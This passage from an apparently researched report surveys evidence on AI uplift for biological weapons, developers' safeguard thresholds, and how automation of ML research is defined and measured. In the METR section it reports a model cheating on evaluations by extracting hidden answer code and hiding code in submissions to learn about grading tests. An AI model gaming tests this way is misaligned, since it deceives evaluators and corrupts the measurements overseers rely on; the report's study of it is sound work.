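The trial also measured the control group's success rate, which researchers had argued about beforehand. One of its organisers, writing for METR, says a future trial with an uplift of, say, 15 percentage points would now be much easier to interpret. This trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a leading set of biology questions, and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The organiser therefore proposes a trial every six months or so to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide, and says the main obstacle is finding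 people who can run one, more than money. The UK has already set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One of the lab's aims is to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

As of November 2026, no published laboratory trial appears to have tested 2026 models or measured how much AI helps trained scientists. The lack of trials with trained scientists matters most for the PhD student. METR's post calls for pilot studies of expert uplift now, because these studies will be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and more capable participants need closer oversight.

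### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Participants in both groups of the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them. Many people read the trial as proof that AI can't replace practical skill, but it may be that a physical technique is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials for one of the tasks. Only 12 of them (21%) finished it, which made the hands-on part look like the main obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, points to a different problem. It examined the chat transcripts and notebooks for a step that required no manual skill, choosing the right components for the task.

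Many of the 56 had asked for a mix of right and wrong components, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 29 people used both the right components and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, so the hands-on part was perhaps only half as hard as it had seemed, and bad advice from the models accounted for some of the failures. The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

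Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore show more uplift, though better advice would only help people who follow it. Within the AI group, those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least, and 40% never uploaded a picture. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't recognise a wrong answer or don't know what to ask next.

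### Tacit skill and physical obstacles

Sceptics think that most company tests leave out what makes biological weapons difficult to make. Laboratory work depends partly on somatic tacit knowledge, a physical skill learned through practice, which a written test can't measure. A project also needs equipment, and virologists quoted by Ho and Berg describe suitable laboratories as "expensive to assemble and operate, and difficult to acquire without being noticed". Others stress that biological designs need repeated testing in the real world. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, told the *New York Times* in September 2026 that the net effect of models such as Claude on biological risk was still relatively limited, according to enikos.gr. He thought this could change as models designed for biological research improve.

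Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, answer the first objection by separating easy skills from difficult ones. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision and within weeks without it, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They note that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. In their view, the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience offers less protection than many people assume.

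The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. More than half the control group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, although the researchers had expected the task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. That fits Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. But fewer than 7% of either group finished the three core tasks, so someone who learns one technique quickly may still be far from able to complete a project. And if novices can learn the basics from videos, AI can add less at that stage and would have to help more with the judgement that takes years to develop, which the VCT is designed to measure.

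Ho and Berg respond to the point about equipment by saying that many people already have access to a laboratory. The PhD student is one of them, so the main question in that case is whether the model can supply the specialist judgement the student lacks. Planning trials with PhD-level biologists suggest that models can increasingly do this on paper.

Making a pathogen is only part of an attack. Most evaluations cover the laboratory work, and a SecureBio researcher told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a nerve agent but failed to release it as first planned, and killed 14 people when it could have killed hundreds. Existing laboratory trials can't measure whether AI would help attackers avoid that kind of failure.

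### How developers decide

Developers have to choose safeguards for each model before anyone can run a trial like Active Site's. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as having reached its High level for biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, and was applying that level's safeguards as a precaution. According to Transformer, OpenAI still described GPT-5.2 that December as "on the cusp" of giving such help. Outsiders can therefore infer from a High rating which safeguards apply, but not that OpenAI has found the model able to give such help.

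Anthropic took a similar approach to Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, so it applied AI Safety Level 3, a set of stronger protections against theft and misuse. By February 2026, the justification had changed. Transformer reports that Anthropic applied the same level to Opus 4.6 on the basis of its "demonstrated capabilities", while admitting it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift.

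Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities (for known weapons) but not CB-2 capabilities (for novel ones). Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 in the biological tests. It shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and Anthropic says these weaknesses limit its ability to substitute for scarce human experts.

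Anthropic began applying the safeguards for known weapons when it could no longer show that a model was safe, but it withholds the CB-2 rating because it has seen models fail in specific ways. Withholding the rating is reasonable as long as the testers got the models' best performance. However, a later model may overcome those weaknesses before anyone has measured how much it helps a real team of experts.

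Caution makes sense when the possible harm is enormous and safeguards cause little disruption by comparison, but they still hinder some research. According to Help Net Security, the filters on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, block most biology research tasks and pass them to an older model. Most of the people affected are presumably doing legitimate work. Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than with the previous version and says the protection is just as strong. Researchers can also apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model with looser filters.

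A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten such filters within days or weeks of release if a later trial finds more uplift than expected. METR's post points out that this makes it tolerable to release some models before the slower evidence is in, as long as misuse in the meantime is unlikely. The argument fails for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot take back the copies.

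## What counts as automating ML research

Filters on a released model don't address the third threshold, the automation of ML research, because a developer can use a model for its own research before releasing it. This research, called AI R&D, produces better AI systems. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) write that AI is increasingly integral to AI R&D at leading companies, and that some observers take this as evidence that full automation is coming.

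But a tool can be integral to research that still depends entirely on people. Some definitions of automated research are therefore based on the share of the work that AI does, and others on how much progress would be lost without people or how much faster progress has become. The choice of definition matters most to people who expect powerful AI soon. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that when someone expects it within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast wait.

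### The share of the work

OpenAI has named two of its milestones after jobs. In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, it defined an "automated research intern" as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached this milestone. The next is an "automated AI researcher". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building one among the company's main goals, along with finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop.

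Calling an AI system an "intern" or a "researcher" doesn't establish what share of ML research it automates. An intern's contribution depends on how much of the research divides into well-defined tasks and how often somebody has to redo them. A "researcher" could be a system that replaces one member of a team or one that runs a whole research programme.

The *Preparedness Framework* also defines its threshold in terms of a job. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. Such assistants would do a lot of extra engineering, but they may add little to progress if researchers are mainly waiting for computing power.

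Karnofsky's tripwire for AI R&D sets a much higher bar. A model meets it if it can do all the tasks of the major capability research teams at a top AI company, or the equivalent, for a similar total cost. In 2024 he estimated that these teams had at most a few hundred people each, and that AI that could replace them could be like adding hundreds of thousands more people.

Anthropic's current threshold is similar. Its models would have to "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Without the cost limit, a model could qualify even if it were far too expensive to use in place of people.

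Anthropic also used to have a lower threshold, for AI that could fully automate entry-level research. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It rewrote the whole policy two weeks later. The version in force since July has only the higher threshold, although Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier ones that are easier to measure.

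### Why a large share can bring a small speed-up

Suppose AI makes a fraction f of the time-critical work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

For example, if AI does 80 days' worth of a 100-day project ten times as fast, those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same. The project then takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. If AI helps with only half of the work, the other 50 days remain, so the speed-up can never exceed 2, however fast the AI is.

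Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. A forum discussion, *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, applies it to AI research. As with remote work, if AI barely helps with the last 1% of the work, the total gain is limited to about 100-fold.

The fraction f is easy to confuse with other shares. Suppose AI writes 80% of a company's code, but writing code used to take only a quarter of the time between an idea and a result, with most of the rest spent waiting for experiments to run. Then f is only 0.2, and research would be just 1.25 times as fast even if the AI wrote its code instantly. Records of how people spend their time after AI speeds up the work can make f look too small. In the 28-day project, the accelerated work takes up only 29% of the time, though it was 80% of the original work.

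The formula assumes that the remaining work stays fixed. A participant in the forum discussion points out that an AI that is very good at choosing experiments could partly make up for experiments being slow. If better choices removed half of the 20 untouched days, the project would take 18 days and the speed-up would be about 5.6. AI can also create work. Ten extra days of checking its results would lengthen the project to 38 days and cut the speed-up to 2.6.

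### Greenblatt's levels

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, leaves part of this problem aside by measuring only labour. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, he counts a model as a "3x AI" if it is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work three times as fast. The baseline is the AI systems available to the public in January 2023. He assumes the company has perhaps six months to adapt and can spend as much on running the AI as on salaries.

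Greenblatt describes four levels:

- **3x AI:** It seems about as smart as a fairly weak junior engineer, but it is very fast, persistent and knowledgeable, and sometimes does very stupid things.
- **10x AI:** It seems about as smart as a median engineer at a top AI company, and keeps the advantages of a 3x AI.
- **Top-human-expert-dominating AI:** It beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks that people can do remotely, at least twice as fast and at a cost within a factor of five.
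- **Very generally superhuman AI:** It is far better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Greenblatt thinks it is very hard to say much about such systems.

A 3x AI does not triple the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt assumes that two-fifths of progress comes from software, such as better algorithms, and that AI leaves the rest unchanged. He also assumes that some of the extra labour goes to waste because the company doesn't have enough computing power for all the experiments its faster staff could run. If Y is the labour acceleration and t is the fraction of the gain lost in this way, then

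overall pace = 2/5 × [1 + (Y − 1)(1 − t)] + 3/5

With Y = 3 and a loss of 25%, AI progress is 1.6 times as fast as before. For a 10x AI, he estimates about 3.2, which implies a loss of nearly 40%. He expects computing power to become a tighter constraint as labour accelerates.

This formula gives very different results from Amdahl's law. If software were two-fifths of the work and AI made that part ten times as fast with no loss, Greenblatt's formula would give 4.6 and Amdahl's law would give about 1.6. Greenblatt adds the contributions of software and hardware because the two can improve in parallel. Amdahl's law suits the steps of a single project, where an experiment can't start until someone has written the code. AI research involves both parallel and sequential work.

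Readers found cases that the labour measure handles badly. One pointed out that companies train reasoning models partly on data that older models generated or graded, and that the method might not work without those models, so an older model could already count as more than a 2x AI. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do or typically do. The reader answered that this restriction could miss a model that was mediocre at employees' usual tasks but so good at mass-producing training environments that it caused very rapid progress.

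Greenblatt then suggested counting either labour sped up twofold or overall progress sped up more than 1.5 times. He also said he wished he had included a level for full automation of AI R&D, which probably comes before AI that beats top experts at everything. An automated AI researcher might not need to match human vision, for example.

### How much faster progress has to go

Karnofsky, OpenAI and Anthropic also define thresholds by the pace of progress. Karnofsky notes that AI might never work the way a human researcher does but still speed up research just as much.

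| Threshold | Required pace | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | A "dramatic acceleration" | 2022–2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Five times as fast, for several months | 2024 |
| Anthropic | Twice as fast | The pace expected without significant AI contributions, and the fastest extended pace seen without them |

Anthropic defines doubling the rate as making as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, together they give a ninefold gain. Fitting two such years into one would give an 81-fold gain, and fitting in five, the pace of OpenAI's Critical level, would give a gain of about 59,000-fold (9⁵).

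Anthropic revised its wording in April 2026 because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is usually much easier than doubling progress. Greenblatt estimates that even making staff three times as fast would speed up overall progress only 1.6-fold, which is less than double.

It must also be plausible that AI, rather than extra staff or chips, caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. This differs from a twofold AI-attributable acceleration, which means that progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI. Suppose AI research becomes so difficult that its pace would halve without AI, but AI keeps it constant. The AI-attributable acceleration is then twofold, but overall progress is no faster than before.

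In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that this would not cross its threshold, which is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement AI makes to AI makes the next one easier. Anthropic argues that if other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, there is a strong case for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate. That is reasonable if the obstacles are lasting, but if they are temporary, such as a shortage of chips, progress could jump when they disappear, without the threshold having been crossed beforehand. Anthropic says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

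OpenAI's Critical level can be met in either of two ways. The early indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The late indicator is an improvement as large as the step from the model o1 to its successor o3 in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), with that pace sustained for several months. If confirming this took four months, AI would meanwhile have advanced as much as it would have in 20 months at the 2024 pace. This is a serious drawback because OpenAI's policy is to halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's test can give an earlier warning because it also counts a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed. OpenAI's definitions may change in the rewrite that Constantin reported.

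Any test of speed also needs a measure of progress. Counting model generations is unreliable because a developer can release smaller improvements more often. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI also published the perplexity of its models over time. Such records would help outsiders see whether progress is accelerating, but not how much AI contributed to the acceleration.

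### If the people left

In a set of predictions from early 2026, Cotra proposed a test for full automation of AI R&D that doesn't require a past year as a baseline. AI R&D would be fully automated if the leading AI company fired all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks then slowed by less than 25%. She calls the figure "pretty arbitrary", and later described the whole range around it in Planned Obsolescence.

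Cotra points out that, up to now, removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would have cut its output to zero. Modern farms have tractors and combine harvesters, but if nobody could do farm work, the machines would sit idle and everyone would starve. She uses "adequacy" for the first departure from this pattern, when machines can make at least some progress without people, however slowly. At parity, removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people would. At supremacy, removing the people would speed progress up.

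The hypothetical numbers in this table show how the levels relate to each other. Progress with both people and AI is always 100.

| Level | AI alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 50 |
| Parity | 45 | 40 |
| Full automation (25% definition) | 80 | 25 |
| Supremacy | 110 | 10 |

AI reaches parity when it can make more progress alone than people can alone. People may still be much better at many important subtasks, and in the table, a company that fired them at parity would lose more than half its progress. At supremacy, research would be like chess, where a person working with a program can do no better than defer to it on every move, so paying for the person wins no extra games.

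AI could speed up research greatly without reaching adequacy. Cotra thinks farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, which would mean that machines make farming more than ten times as productive, even though they can't farm alone. AI could likewise make research ten times as fast while people still did one essential part of it. In that case, an AI company could cross the speed thresholds set by Anthropic and OpenAI, but its research would still stop if its researchers left.

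Cotra intended the 25% definition to describe AI somewhat beyond parity, but AI could technically meet it before reaching parity. If AI alone could make 80% of the progress and people alone could make 90%, firing the people would reduce progress by only 20%, but they would still be more important than the AI. This could happen if AI and people were good at the same things and added little to each other's work.

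The definition also sets no limit on cost, unlike Karnofsky's tripwire and Anthropic's test of full substitution. Those two are stricter in another respect, because they require AI that could take over all the research at a similar cost and standard, which means there would be little or no loss if the people left.

Cotra applies the same three levels separately to AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants. AI could therefore reach supremacy in research while people still made all its chips. This separation is useful because some people doubt that AI will ever run the physical side. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, for example, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says self-sustaining AI might never exist. Even if he is right, AI could still automate research done on computers.

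### Why adequacy could pass unnoticed

Cotra doesn't think AI has reached adequacy in AI R&D. She expects that if teams of AI agents replaced all the researchers, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy, because agents can now run for a long time, start other agents and leave notes for each other. Tens of thousands of them, writing huge amounts of terrible code, might advance the field a little over several years.

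Nobody is likely to test directly whether AI can do ML research alone. When AI can only just manage it, a company that handed the work over would give up nearly all its progress. It would have to keep its researchers away for months or years while the agents used chips that people could have used far better. A trial with a few chips would sacrifice less progress, but agents that managed a small project might still get stuck on a frontier model.

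Parity is also hard to observe directly, since a company would have to compare two losses it wants to avoid. It could temporarily take AI away from some researchers, but people who have organised their work around AI may be slower without it than they were before they had it. Supremacy would be easier to notice, because a company that kept people in charge would fall behind a rival that didn't.

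## How AI's part in ML research is measured

No company is likely to test how far AI gets without its human researchers, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. They test models on software tasks, examine companies' records, run trials with and without AI, and check whether the capabilities of new models are improving faster. The results can seem inconsistent, mostly because they measure different things. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

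### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in a few minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long a human expert would take on each task, has the model attempt the tasks, and fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time:

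P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the 50% time horizon, since P is one half when t equals h. β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which matters more to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking all of it.

Two models can both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours and still differ greatly in reliability. The 80% horizon is 6 hours if β is 2 but only 45 minutes if β is 0.5, because the model with the lower β fails fairly often even on short tasks.

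The fitting itself can introduce errors. METR (2026) found that its regression had mistakenly included a penalty term that inflated recent models' time horizons. Removing the term in March 2026 lowered some of those horizons by as much as 20%.

### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if its tasks include some that the model can do and some that it can't. If the model completes nearly all of them, the data fit a horizon of 20 hours about as well as one of 200 hours.

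Long tasks are scarce. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But people had been timed on only five of those 31, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. If the estimates are too high, so are the time horizons reported for the strongest models.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, compared with 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. An apparent jump between two recent models may therefore be noise. METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and considers higher values unreliable with its current tasks.

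Time horizons are also hard to measure when a model cheats. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts in which it cheated. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to grade it.

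| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None stated |

Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success measures skill at exploiting the test. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

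METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI R&D. METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for any of the leading models released since.

Adding more long tasks would narrow the intervals but would not make the tests more like research. Lee notes that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while people at work often have to decide what needs doing, deal with colleagues and adapt to changing goals. Experts may also disagree about whether a finished piece of research is good. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence that a model can do much of the engineering in AI R&D, but weaker evidence that it can choose which experiments to run.

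### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

Company records cover actual research work, including its messy parts. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At AL0, AI has no part in the work. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

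Anthropic calculated percentages by examining records such as Slack messages and having its own models rate how much of the work AI did. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the collaborating level or above, and none was at AL5.

The rise is too large to dismiss, but the exact figure depends on the raters. A model may give too much credit to work by a similar model, or to work that people documented well. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Claude can also improve a great deal without its work moving up a level. If it goes from needing constant correction to needing almost none, but people still direct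 it closely, the work stays at AL3.

OpenAI compares how long its agents run with how long its people work. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running, so this is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total human working time.

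An agent can run for an hour without producing anything useful, so OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Among tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine, success rates generally rose between January and July. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

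Frequent intervention is compatible with OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction. But OpenAI set no minimum success rate or limit on human help, so outsiders can't tell how close the system came to failing. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

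Another measure is how much of a company's code AI writes. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share in the low single digits before February 2025.

| Figure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 26% "led" | Work that Claude can mostly complete from a high-level prompt | How much each piece of work matters |
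| Over 80% of merged code | Code that Anthropic accepted | Research other than coding |
| 3.1 agent-workdays | Hours that agents ran, per hour of human work | Whether the agents achieved anything |

Suppose a researcher spends a day deciding which experiment to run, while three agents each spend eight hours writing code for an earlier one. OpenAI's measure counts three agent-workdays per human workday. If the researcher merges the code, AI's share of the merged code is 100%. A rater who counts the decision and the coding as two equal pieces of work might say that AI led 50%. If the researcher discards the code instead, the agent-workdays still count, but the code no longer counts toward AI's share of merged code.

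The same measure can also mean different things at different companies. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, which would be 90,000 agent-workdays a day if they ran around the clock. To compare this with OpenAI's 3.1, we would need to know how many people's work to divide it by. Anthropic's total also covers research and engineering on one platform, while OpenAI's figure covers its research organisation, including some managers and infrastructure staff.

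### From eight times the code to faster research

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. According to The Decoder, Anthropic warned that this figure overstates the gain in productivity, which its staff put at about fourfold in their median estimate. By then, code review had become a bottleneck because people still had to do it.

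Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the extra code to estimate the change in each researcher's total output. He assumed that a line of code was as useful and concise as it was before 2025. With that assumption, every standard economic model he tried gave a gain from coding agents of more than twofold. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

A simple model shows why the assumption about quality matters. Economists often represent output that needs two inputs like this:

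output = code^c × other work^(1 − c)

If c is one-third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. If half of that code is padding, the useful amount rises only fourfold and output rises about 1.6-fold. AI tends to write more code than a person would for the same purpose, and it makes it easy to write some code that was not worth the effort before. A line count doesn't show how much of the increase comes from either effect.

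Even a reliable measure of researchers' output would not measure AI progress. OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the computing power available to them had also grown greatly since 2025, so some of the increase would probably have happened without agents.

### When people misjudge their own speed

Surveying researchers avoids the problem of counting lines of code, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR showed this in 2025 with a randomised trial, described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*. The trial involved 16 experienced developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for several years. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Most developers chose the coding tool Cursor Pro with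 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

In METR's randomised trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and even afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. Because METR randomised the tasks and not the people, a difference in skill between two groups of developers can't explain the result. But the trial covered only 16 developers, working on projects they knew well with models that are now very old, so it provides little evidence of how much AI helps today. The finding that developers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed will probably stay relevant for longer.

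In February, METR (2026) reported new data on developers' speed as part of an effort to better assess AI R&D acceleration. Repeating the original experiment becomes harder as AI improves. Developers who rely on AI may refuse to join a study that takes it away for half their tasks. Those who do join may hold back the tasks for which they most want AI, because they might have to do them without it. Both kinds of selection remove cases in which AI helps a lot, so the trial would understate its effect. Higher pay might bring some developers back, but a company that wanted an accurate answer would have to randomise work that people can't withhold.

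Company surveys have no control group. Anthropic's estimate of a 12-fold gain came from informal Slack polls about its most capable internal model. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

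Developers in the 2025 trial took 1.19 times as long with AI but believed they had taken about 0.8 times as long, an error of roughly 1.5-fold. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce the 12-fold gain in productivity to 8-fold, which is still well above the doubling of progress. Much of the remaining gap may be real gains on individual tasks that don't speed up the company, because its researchers still have to wait for computing power, code review or decisions.

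A survey can also mislead if its wording is poor or its sample is too small. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models could not yet automate research. Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers. It also objected that the argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it.

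### Whole research projects

A model could do every small task in a research project and still fail to produce a worthwhile result. For example, a group of agents given a question with no published answer might do all the engineering but choose an experiment that doesn't answer the question. The researchers who posed it would then reject the result.

An unpublished question is useful because a model can't have memorised the answer. The researchers who posed it would be in a good position to notice a weak experiment, but they might also prefer results that resemble their own.

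Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are AI agents that worked on a problem with a clear score. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and the agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A method's score is the share of a performance gap it recovers. If the stronger model would score 60 under poor supervision and 80 under ideal supervision, a method that brings it to 70 recovers half the gap. In an April 2026 project, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude agents recovered 97% of the gap, while two human researchers had recovered 23%.

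The agents had a score to improve, so they could try an idea, check the result and try again. Open questions have no such score, so an expert has to judge each answer. A lot of AI R&D work, such as making training cheaper without making the model worse, does have a clear score, so agents could speed up AI R&D considerably even if they were bad at open-ended research. However, an agent that optimises one score may find a method that works only in that test, so somebody has to check whether it works elsewhere.

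### Looking for a doubling in the results

If AI is making research faster, new models should eventually improve faster. The simplest check is to fit one line to the capability scores of a company's models before some date and another to the scores after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means the rate of progress has doubled.

A doubling in the rate of progress takes time to detect. Suppose an index normally rises by 12 points a year and then begins to rise by 24. After three months, new models will be only three points above the old trend. If individual models usually land within three points of the trend anyway, the difference could easily be chance. After a year, the difference is 12 points, well outside the usual variation.

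Choosing the date after looking at the data can also create the appearance of a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guards against this by fitting several kinds of curve, such as a straight line and one that gets steeper, and testing how well each predicts scores left out of the fit. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new type of model can speed up progress whether or not AI did any of the research behind it, so acceleration does not by itself show that AI is automating ML research.

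In November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study of one company. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

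Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's own published estimates had been lower. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 then put it at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it also covers newer models that Anthropic had not released, including three that finished training between July and October. Thezvi thinks one could argue that the released models alone show a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

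This partly explains why the September estimate was well below METR's, even though the share of work that Claude led had risen from almost nothing to 26% in six months. A model released in September reflects research from earlier in the year, when Claude led much less of the work. The automation index also counts work that may not have been slowing research down. If Claude takes on a quarter of the tasks but the company still has to wait for the same experiments, its models won't improve much faster.

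METR identified several reasons why its estimate could be wrong. The index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, and AI may be improving faster on these than on other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster by comparison. The estimate could also soon become too low if Anthropic automates more kinds of research.

Some researchers would prefer a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks, which need replacing whenever models master them. OpenAI has proposed one, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On the main evaluation set in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40%, and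 then to more than 45%.

Perplexity can miss large gains. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being nearly three years apart. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. The improvement came mostly from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't cover. Perplexity scores are also hard to compare across companies, because they divide text into different units and train on different data.

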